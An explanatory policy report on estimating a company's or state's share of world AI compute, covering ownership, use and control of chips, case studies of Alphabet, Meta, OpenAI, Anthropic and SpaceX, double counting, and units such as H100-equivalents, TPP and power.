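# Measuring an actor's share of frontier AI compute

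## What a compute share is and why it is hard to measure

A compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that one actor, such as a company or a state, has on a given date. It matters for export policy, where some US lawmakers want to limit China's capacity to a fraction of America's. It would also matter for any rule that stopped one AI developer from acquiring too much of the world's capacity. Both the actor's capacity and the world total have to be estimated, because nobody keeps a public count of the world's AI chips and the companies with the most chips disclose little about how many they have.

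### What AI chips do

Training an AI model, or running one to answer a user, takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip is a processor built for this work, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. A laptop's processor can do the same arithmetic, but far less efficiently. "Compute" here means the capacity of a set of AI chips, measured in operations per second. Many writers use the same word for the total number of operations used to train a model.

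The total number of operations is the average rate multiplied by time. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2024, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore has a peak rate of about 10²⁰. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, and Dean assumes 40%. At that level, 100 days of training on the cluster add up to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

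Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI because chips are physical objects, while algorithms and datasets are easy to copy. In 2020, OpenAI researchers pointed out that chips are "countable, trackable, and inspectable" (quoted in the magazine Asterisk, 2023). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) develops the point at length. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the paper argues that large-scale compute is detectable (the data centers are huge and draw as much electricity as a small town), excludable (a supplier can refuse to provide it), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. A count could also ignore nearly all of the world's electronics, because in 2022 high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000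 of all chips.

The counting is still hard in practice. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a commentary on the same paper, notes that many of the mechanisms it explores have been studied only superficially.

### From the factory to the lab

Making an AI chip involves several companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines for the smallest chips, and a policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) put their price at $150 million to $200 million each. TSMC, in Taiwan, runs those machines and makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Other companies design the chips. Vanderbilt University estimated Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at 80% to 95% in 2023. Nvidia's share of all new AI compute was smaller, about 60% that year by Dean's estimate, mostly because Google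 makes TPUs for itself with help from the chip firm Broadcom.

Packaging follows fabrication and joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix supplies about 60% of that memory. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production through 2027 more than processor fabrication would. Server makers then build the chips into machines and sell them to whoever is equipping a data center.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest data-center owners: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. These five own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Google alone owns about a quarter. All of them except Meta rent part of their compute to others through large cloud businesses.

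Some of the frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI models, rent their compute. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon. Other customers also rent a great deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so the hyperscalers' fleets are a poor measure of how much compute the labs have.

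Chips are easiest to count at the start of this chain, but a compute share depends on who uses them at the end. A handful of firms make nearly all the chips and know how many they ship, but may not know who will be using a given chip two years later. The buyer knows where the chip is, and the cloud provider knows which account is renting it this month. A chip can also pass from one lab to another without being moved, because only the rental contract changes.

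### The formula, and four choices inside it

The calculation itself is short:

compute share = the actor's compute ÷ the world total, with both in the same unit and on the same date

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, some old and some new, with the combined capacity of 20 million H100s, which analysts would write as 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e). An invented company, Northwind, owns 2 million recent chips, each with the capacity of two H100s, for a total of 4 million H100e. It rents out half of that capacity. All of Northwind's chips are running, but 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e are still in crates or waiting for electricity. Over the following year, the world total doubles and Northwind buys no more chips.

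| What the count takes in | Northwind | World | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity it owns | 4M H100e | 20M H100e | 20% |
| Capacity it uses itself | 2M H100e | 20M H100e | 10% |
| Chips it owns, one by one | 2M chips | 20M chips | 10% |
| Capacity it owns, against running capacity only | 4M H100e | 16M H100e | 25% |
| Capacity it owns, a year later | 4M H100e | 40M H100e | 10% |

Under a 15% cap, Northwind breaks the rule on the first and fourth lines of the table and complies on the other three. Every figure is exact, so the results differ only because of four choices: whose chips to count, which unit to use, which total to divide by and which date to measure on.

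The same choices move real figures about as much. One is whether to count the chips an actor owns or the chips it uses. Dean estimated that Google owned 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 but used only around 30% of its fleet to develop advanced AI, or about 6% of the world's total. OpenAI owned almost no compute but used about 5%. Owned compute, used compute and controlled compute (chips whose work an actor can decide and reassign) are three different quantities, and anyone setting a cap would have to specify which one it limits.

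The US House Select Committee on China (2025) objected in a June letter to a reported export limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates. Chips get faster, so a limit on their number permits more computing power every year. The committee wanted the limit set in total computing power instead.

The worldwide total depends on which chips count as AI chips and on the date. Dean counts roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. He estimated that OpenAI's rented fleet at the end of 2024 was 460,000 H100 equivalents, or 5.4% of the 8.5 million worldwide. He projected a worldwide total of 18 million for the end of 2025, of which the same fleet would be 2.6%.

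Published estimates of China's share differ partly because they count different things. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives China 15% of global AI compute capacity. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is just over 5%, which excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world total, ten percentage points are about 2 million H100e, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggled chips number in the millions. Renting might explain more of it. Dean's estimate of 14% for the end of 2024 is based on the compute China uses. It counts all the compute of the four largest Chinese technology companies and half of what the "rest of the world" owned, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

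### Caps on shares and caps on operations

A share cap is a rule that no actor's compute share may exceed a set percentage. Most limits in the AI governance literature are instead a fixed number of operations. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy recommendations on extinction risk, proposed that governments prohibit any AI system above 10²⁴ operations. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass that limit in about seven hours. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also uses "cap" for a fixed limit, and *Keep the Future Human* would combine a hard cap on the computation that goes into each model with a limit on the rate of computation. The thresholds that governments adopted were milder. According to *Compute Governance Literature Review*, a 2023 US order attached reporting duties to models above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act did so for models above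 10²⁵.

An inspector can check a fixed limit on a model from the records of its training run, but checking a cap on a chip holder's share of compute also requires an estimate of what everyone else holds. The amount a share cap permits also changes with the world total. Dean expected world compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, and at that rate a company at a 10% cap could more than double its compute every year and stay legal. A company could also break the cap without buying a chip if others retired theirs or if statisticians revised the world total downward.

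Almost all proposals to limit compute by share come from US export policy, and they limit countries or the places where a company may put its chips. The most elaborate was the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It required cloud companies with trusted status to keep at least half of their total computing power in the United States, and let them place no more than a quarter outside a first tier of close allies and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The White House expected the 7% to come to hundreds of thousands of chips (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The rule also set absolute limits (Clifford Chance, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The Commerce Department later announced that it was rescinding the rule (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves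 the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

The diffusion rule's percentages had one great practical merit. The denominator was the company's own fleet, which the company could count.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed a limit that would be much harder to check. He wants to cap China's aggregate AI compute at 10% of America's, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). In a later version, exports would stop whenever the US lead fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it recovered. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, suggests aiming for a slightly smaller lead, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. It estimates that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar's threshold falls within that range, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether his rule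 would currently allow exports.

The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200 uses a narrower ratio. An exporter must certify, with evidence, that the processing performance it ships to China and Macau stays below 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there (Mayer Brown, 2026). The comparison covers one product at a time, and the seller has both figures, but outsiders disagree about how many chips the rule allows. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumed that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to US customers, and calculated a ceiling of 850,000 for China. AI Frontiers says the ceiling could be as high as 2 million. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, Washington also limits each approved Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s.

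Public sources show no law, as of October 2026, that caps the share of the world's compute an AI developer may hold, although lawmakers have imposed share caps in other fields. Detailed proposals for such a cap are also hard to find. People who worry about concentrated power in AI tend to recommend other remedies. For example, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers disclose how they use their compute, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating the AI oligopoly in advance because antitrust suits come too late to work well.

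### Where the numbers could come from

Five kinds of record could supply the two halves of the division:

- Company accounts show what chipmakers earn and what their customers spend, and analysts can work back from the money to the chips.
- A chip registry, an official list of who holds which chips, would give ownership directly if holders reported every sale, move and disposal.
- Cloud providers' customer data could connect a rented chip to the lab that is using it.
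- Data-center reports on power and equipment limit how many chips a site could plausibly be running, and outsiders can compare them with satellite images.
- Tracking of single chips, starting from the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on them, could follow hardware after its first sale.

Several of these depend on what companies choose to declare, and the United Nations paper warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

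Of the five, only the accounts already cover most of the market, and they are much less complete where companies or governments have reasons for secrecy. AI Frontiers lists what an estimate of China's compute alone would need: the chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling, and how long each kind of chip lasts. For Huawei's production of AI chips in 2025, which is just one part of the factory output, the Trump administration estimated 200,000 and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

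## Ownership, use and control of compute

A cap can attribute chips to a company by ownership, by use or by control, and each of these needs a more exact rule.

Under an ownership rule, a chip counts toward whoever bought it, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts toward Microsoft. Epoch AI follows this rule in its dataset of chip owners, although it assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". Under a use rule, a chip counts toward the company that has it available for its own research, training and serving of models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second dataset that follows this rule and counts a rented chip even while it sits idle.

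Under a control rule, a chip counts toward whoever could move it from serving customers to a training run within a day. Of the three measures, control is probably the closest to people's concerns about concentrated compute, because a company preparing an unusually large training run could use every chip it can reassign, regardless of what those chips did last month. Control is also the hardest to measure. Purchase records show who owns a chip and rental contracts show who uses it, but control depends on the detailed terms of those contracts and on decisions inside companies. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of controlled compute for any company.

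### Alphabet and OpenAI at the end of 2025

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned about 5.0 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or 25%. But its AI lab, Google DeepMind, could use only part of that compute.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models used 1.6 million H100e of Alphabet's compute, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.6 million. It first excludes the roughly 31% of Alphabet's chips that had probably arrived too recently to be running, which leaves 3.4 million H100e. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took up about 35% of that half, mainly to serve Gemini to businesses, and about 57% of the other half, for research and consumer products. Together that is 46% of the running chips. Epoch AI says the estimate involves "significant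 guesswork".

The central estimate is that Alphabet itself used 10% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide. Most of the drop from 25% comes from other people using Alphabet's chips, since all of its running chips made up about 21% of that total.

OpenAI, which rents its chips, used about 1.7 million H100e, or 11% of the total. A 15% cap on ownership would therefore restrict Alphabet but not OpenAI, however much compute OpenAI rented. Neither company would exceed a 15% cap on use. The estimates are too imprecise to tell which of the two labs used more compute.

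By the same rough estimates, Alphabet controls the internal half of its running fleet (1.7 million H100e) and could reassign any of those chips, including the ones used for search and advertising. It could also reassign the chips that serve Gemini to businesses (0.6 million) if it were willing to let those customers down. The remaining 1.1 million mostly serve outside customers, and to reassign them Alphabet would have to break contracts or wait for them to run out. OpenAI can move its rented chips between research and serving users, so it controls about as much compute as it uses.

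| End of 2025 | Owned (of 20M H100e sold) | Used for the lab's work (of 16M running) | Controlled, roughly (of 16M running) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5.0M, 25% | 1.6M, 10% (Google DeepMind) | 2.3M, 14% |
| OpenAI | close to 0% | 1.7M, 11% | 1.7M, 11% |

A company could evade a cap on compute by exploiting the differences between ownership, use and control. Alphabet could get under an ownership cap by selling data centers to an investor and renting them back. A use cap would prevent this, but Alphabet could still keep any number of chips in its cloud and advertising businesses and transfer them to DeepMind after an inspection. A control cap would cover both cases, but inspectors would have to judge what a company could do with its chips, which is much harder than observing what it does with them.

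### Recommender systems inside Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Its frontier lab is Meta Superintelligence Labs, but Meta uses a large part of the fleet for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are now large transformers, the same family of models as chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs.

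Meta doesn't publish how it splits its compute between recommenders and its AI lab. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI, but core-business spending includes things unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example: if 70% of the spending went to AI, recommenders could account for as little as 30% of the AI part and Meta's statement would still be true. Some industry analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

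Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses 52% of the running chips, with a 90% interval of 33% to 81% that it describes as "vibe-sy". Across that interval, the lab's share of the world's running compute ranges from about 3.5% to 9%. Under a control rule, the estimate would not be needed, because all 1.7 million H100e would count, or about 11% of the world's running compute.

People disagree about whether chips that run recommender systems should count toward a company's share. Meta can move a chip from recommending videos to training a language model without anyone's permission. But its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and Meta credits the recommenders with much of its recent growth, so it would lose a lot of revenue if it moved all of them. A rule could count only the chips that a company could plausibly spare, but someone would have to decide which chips those are, and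 Meta would know far more about that than the regulator.

### A lab's model on a cloud company's chips

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs them on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models in a similar way. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it is third-party inference when the requests come from another company's customers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for third-party inference differently.

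When customers use Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records everything they pay as its own revenue, pays for the chips and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and paid nothing for the chips. It has received no share since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its estimate for Anthropic includes third-party inference and its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves it out.

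Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could increase OpenAI's total by up to roughly 25%, from 1.7 million to about 2.2 million H100e, or from 11% to 14% of running compute. For Anthropic, the evidence suggests an increase of about 10%. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. If those shares were 20% to 40% of the sales they were paid on, the sales came to around $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of what Anthropic earned from running its models. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so those sales used a smaller fraction of its compute, about a tenth.

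That fraction may have grown since. OpenAI has estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 would have been $22 billion rather than $30 billion under OpenAI's own accounting method. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in a low number, but the estimate suggests that sales through cloud providers had become a bigger part of Anthropic's business.

A control rule would probably assign these chips to the cloud companies. As Epoch AI noted in its May 2026 newsletter, OpenAI doesn't have operational control over them and so can't switch them to research. Under a use rule, the answer depends on the purpose of the cap. The chips matter as much as any others if the cap is meant to limit how much of the world's AI work depends on one lab's models, but they don't matter if it is meant to limit how much compute a lab can put into its next model.

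The rule for attributing compute should not depend only on who pays for the chips. If it did, a lab just above its cap could ask its cloud partner to pay for them in exchange for more of the revenue. The lab's measured compute would fall even though the same chips were still running the same model.

### The Colossus rental

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from its competitor SpaceX. SpaceX had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February and now runs its lab as SpaceXAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts Colossus 1 at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 280,000 H100e. The deal also covers part of the newer Colossus 2. Musk said he was comfortable with the deal partly because SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, according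 to Euronews (2026).

Use of 280,000 H100e moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, but their ownership didn't change. That amount is nearly a quarter of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI had perhaps 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e left. SpaceX's published measure of its capacity wouldn't change, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines capacity as the number of GPUs installed in the company's data centers multiplied by their power draw, regardless of who uses them.

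Control depends on how easily SpaceX can take the chips back. The prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), sets a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 but lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. News coverage tended to lead with the three-year term, as did Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which also mentions the notice period. Musk later called the agreement a 180-day lease that either side can then cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. He had also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not include that condition, and Euronews reported no confirmation that the contract contains it.

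Anthropic decides what Colossus 1 does this week, but SpaceX could be deciding a few months from now. A control rule therefore needs a time window, so that a chip counts toward a company if the company could redirect it within, say, 30 or 120 days. With a 30-day window, only Anthropic controls Colossus 1. With a 120-day window, both companies control it once the initial 180 days are over. The longer window seems reasonable because a lab that plans a large training run can give notice well before it needs the chips. The choice wouldn't affect most rentals. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical, and a cloud company that has signed one without an early exit can't take the chips back within either window.

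### Contracts before the chips arrive

News outlets report large cloud deals when companies sign them, often long before any chips are running. In late 2025, they reported that Meta had agreed to rent compute from CoreWeave ($14.2 billion through 2031), Google ($10 billion over six years), Oracle (about $20 billion, unconfirmed) and Nebius ($3 billion over five years). At full rate, the deals come to $7 billion or $8 billion a year, which would pay for roughly 640,000 H100e at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

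Very little of the compute Meta had contracted to rent was available by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, made up 65% of its $2 billion in revenue, and that no other customer reached 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the rate it will eventually pay. Epoch AI's central estimate for all of Meta's rented compute at the end of 2025 is 91,000 H100 equivalents, with a 25% chance that Meta had none. Counting the signed contracts would have overstated Meta's rented compute about sevenfold.

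Some suppliers never deliver all the compute they contract to provide. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else but has agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, as a stopgap while demand for its business version of Gemini grows (The Next Web gives the price as $920 million a month). Asianet Newsable reports that if SpaceX missed its September 30 deadline, Google could cancel after a month's grace or keep the GPUs that had arrived and pay proportionally less. Counting chips only on delivery avoids including any that never arrive. A regulator might still want to see the contracts, because they give early warning that a company is about to exceed a compute cap.

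### Joint ventures and chips that belong to lenders

Even ownership of a data center can be hard to determine. Developers and outside investors own part of some xAI sites, often through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold one asset), and the same will be true of Meta's planned Hyperion data center. Epoch AI's owner dataset may credit such sites entirely to the technology company. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know where the compute is going, but a legal cap would need a firmer definition of ownership.

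Suppose Northwind, the invented company from the previous section, owns 20% of a joint venture with 500,000 H100e and rents all of the venture's compute. If the cap counts compute by equity stake, Northwind has 100,000 H100e, and the other 400,000 belong to investors who may never train a model. If the cap counts compute by use, Northwind has all 500,000. A company could finance most of its expansion through such ventures with little change in the share of compute it owns.

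xAI has already tried a related arrangement. One of its subsidiaries sold GPUs to entities of the investment firm Valor and leased them back for its own data centers. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat this as a real sale, because the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips. PwC called it a "failed sale leaseback" and concluded that the leases were in substance loans with the GPUs as collateral. Fortune puts the resulting debt on SpaceX's balance sheet at $9 billion.

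This is mildly encouraging for anyone drafting a cap. Auditors already check who controls an asset instead of relying on the paperwork, and here they did so against the wishes of a very large client. But their test only determines whose balance sheet the GPUs belong on, not whether a company could move them from serving customers to training.

### Counting the same chip twice

If Colossus 1 counts toward both SpaceX, its owner, and Anthropic, its user, its 280,000 H100e appear as 560,000 in the total. Chips that are rented out more than once can be counted more than twice. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. It was almost certainly the customer behind 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A chip that passed from CoreWeave to Microsoft to an AI lab could appear in three companies' reports.

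Lawmakers might deliberately count some compute toward more than one company's share. For example, they could reasonably hold both SpaceX and Anthropic responsible for Colossus 1, since either could train a model on it. All companies' shares would then add up to more than 100%, but this is harmless as long as the world total counts the data center only once.

Adding up companies' reports to get the world total can count rented compute twice. Suppose the true total is 20 million H100e, but an owner and a renter both report the same 4 million, so the sum is 24 million. The measured share of a third company with 5 million would fall from 25% to 21%, which could put it below a cap.

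A chip can also be counted twice for the same company. Adding Alphabet's 5.0 million owned H100e to DeepMind's 1.6 million gives 6.6 million, but DeepMind's chips are already among Alphabet's. Epoch AI avoids this by keeping owners and users in separate datasets, and in the user dataset it subtracts what a parent company rents to others. To avoid the same problem, a cap on both owned and rented chips would need to count everything a company owns, add what it rents from outsiders, and ignore rentals between parts of the same company.

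### Which companies count as one

That procedure requires rules for which related companies to count as one. Without them, the easiest way for a company with 18% to obey a 10% cap would be to split into two firms with 9% each.

Subsidiaries are the easiest case, and financial reporting already deals with them. SpaceX's prospectus combines its past results with those of xAI and the social network X, even for periods when they were separate businesses, because all three were under common control. A cap that used the same common-control test would have treated them as one actor before the mergers. The test should consider votes as well as money. At SpaceX, for example, Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk's holding lets him elect a majority of the board.

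Tesla's case is less clear. Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, and they are working together on a chip factory. But a shared chief executive and a joint project don't amount to common control of the companies' chips, and a regulator would have to look at how Tesla's shareholders vote.

Minority investors are even harder to classify. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both supply it with compute. If any sizable stake were enough to form a group, Anthropic would join Google's. The 500,000 to 700,000 H100e that Anthropic was probably using at two Amazon sites at the end of 2025 would then be added to Alphabet's 5.0 million, bringing the group's share to about 28% of the chips sold. Anthropic would also belong to Amazon's group, and a rule that merged overlapping groups would treat Amazon and Google as a single company. That would be absurd, so the threshold for forming a group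 has to be high, perhaps a majority of votes or the power to appoint most of the board. But a high threshold misses partnerships where a supplier has a lot of influence and few formal rights.

Beneficial-ownership rules, which identify who ultimately owns or controls an asset, could help with some of these cases. Under Rule 13d-3 of the US Securities Exchange Act, an investor counts as the beneficial owner of shares that it has the right to acquire within 60 days. A similar rule could apply to SpaceX and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. The two agreed to develop models together on Colossus, and SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor, which it did later in 2026. Epoch AI described the arrangement at the time as something between a cloud deal and an acquisition. A rule that counted options would have grouped the companies before the purchase, if SpaceX could have exercised its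 option within the rule's time limit. The 60-day limit also resembles the time window for Colossus 1, which applies to a right to take back chips.

A cap on states needs its own rule for which chips count toward each state. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China, which it warns doesn't mean the Chinese government owns them. Projects supported by governments outside the US, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of the chips. In an emergency, a government might be able to requisition all the compute on its territory, including data centers that belong to foreign firms. A cap on what a state controls could therefore cover a very different set of chips from a cap on what its companies own.

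## Adding up different chips in one unit

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count can misrepresent how much compute a company has. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Counting chips alone would give Amazon's deployment a larger total than a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, although each GB200 has nearly four times the rated speed of a Trainium2. Most public estimates therefore weight each kind of chip by its speed and count in H100-equivalents (H100e).

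### The H100-equivalent

A chip's weight in H100e is its peak speed divided by the H100's:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

"8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving their length usually doubles how many a chip can process per second. "Dense" means the chip does every multiplication. Many chips can skip some multiplications when the numbers contain zeros in a fixed pattern, which roughly doubles their theoretical speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that vendors' headline ratings typically assume this shortcut.

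Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second with the shortcut. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides that figure by 72 to get the rate for one chip, then by two to get the dense rate, 2.5 quadrillion. An analyst who forgot the second division would overstate each chip's dense rate by a factor of two.

Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so each chip counts as 0.66 H100e. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips therefore come to about 920,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and the GB200 as about 2.5.

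For older chips that have no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit rate in the formula instead. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so an older chip that matched it at 16 bits would count as only half an H100e. That seems fair for 8-bit work, which the H100 would do twice as fast as the older chip.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit rates because 8-bit numbers are now common both for serving models and for training them at the major labs. Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" but considers operations per second the most useful single measure of a chip. It says the choice of bit length usually makes little difference. The GB200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100s at both 8 and 16 bits.

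### Two fleets of 1,000 megawatts

Suppose one company has 1,000 MW of Trainium2 chips and another has 1,000 MW of the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably used at the end of 2025. That mix had about three Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every two newer Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200). The megawatts are IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt supports about 754 H100e of Trainium2 or 945 H100e of the Nvidia mix.

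| Unit | Trainium2 fleet | Nvidia fleet | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.15 million | 0.58 million | 66/34 |
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 50/50 |
| H100e | 754,000 | 945,000 | 44/56 |

If these were the only AI chips in the world and a rule barred any company from holding more than a 55% share, the Trainium2 owner would break the rule by chip count and the Nvidia owner would break it by H100e. Both would comply if shares were measured by power.

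Anthropic uses many Trainium2 chips, while OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had about 75% as much compute as OpenAI by power at the end of 2025, and 68% as much by H100e. But it had spent only 42% as much on cloud compute during the year. To explain the lower spending, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper to rent, or that the accounts may cover different things. Anthropic's power figure could also be wrong, since it comes from an OpenAI memo to investors.

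### Total processing performance

US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is two operations on a data sheet, so the formula includes a factor of 2. A chip with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one with 300 trillion at 16 bits. The strictest tier of the 2023 controls started at that TPP.

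An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and for most recent chips, dividing the TPP by 15,800 gives roughly the same answer as the H100e formula. The results differ for the older chip without an 8-bit mode. Its TPP would equal the H100's, so it would count as a whole H100 instead of half of one. Counting only 16-bit operations would give the same result. Using either TPP or 16-bit operations therefore raises the share of anyone with a lot of old hardware and lowers the share of companies that have recently bought new chips.

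TPP already has some of the legal detail that a cap would need. The regulation specifies dense rates, takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so a chip's owner can't lower the figure by choosing a different format. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also require exporters that apply for a license to add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment. For H200s going to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. A cap could use these definitions and tests but not the export records, because most of the largest fleets are in the United States.

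### Power, price and memory bandwidth

Power is attractive as a unit because companies disclose it and outsiders can estimate it from a site's equipment, although converting megawatts into chips takes further assumptions. But newer chips do more with the same electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100e of Hopper chips but about 1,210 H100e of GB200s. A company could replace all its Hoppers with GB200s and gain 76% more compute while its share by power stayed the same. A cap on power would also have to specify which equipment's power counts. Epoch AI's sales data include only the rated draw of the chips, which is roughly half of a data center's total draw.

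Purchase cost has the advantage that auditors already check it, but companies pay very different prices for similar chips. Google, for example, doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its TPUs. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, estimates that an hour of TPUv7 use costs the owner 44% less than an hour of GB200 use, although the chips have similar rated speeds. Under a cap measured in dollars, Google's fleet would count as much smaller than an equally fast fleet of Nvidia chips.

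Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 but moves 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. An H200 therefore counts as 1.43 H100s by bandwidth, but exactly one by H100e or TPP. If one company had a million H200s and another had a million H100s, the first company's share of their combined total would be 50% by H100e and 59% by bandwidth.

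### Why chips fall short of their ratings

All of these units measure what a chip could do, but chips in real use do much less. The usual measure for training is model FLOPs utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the rate of operations required by the model's own calculations, divided by the combined peak rate of the chips. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter the model uses.

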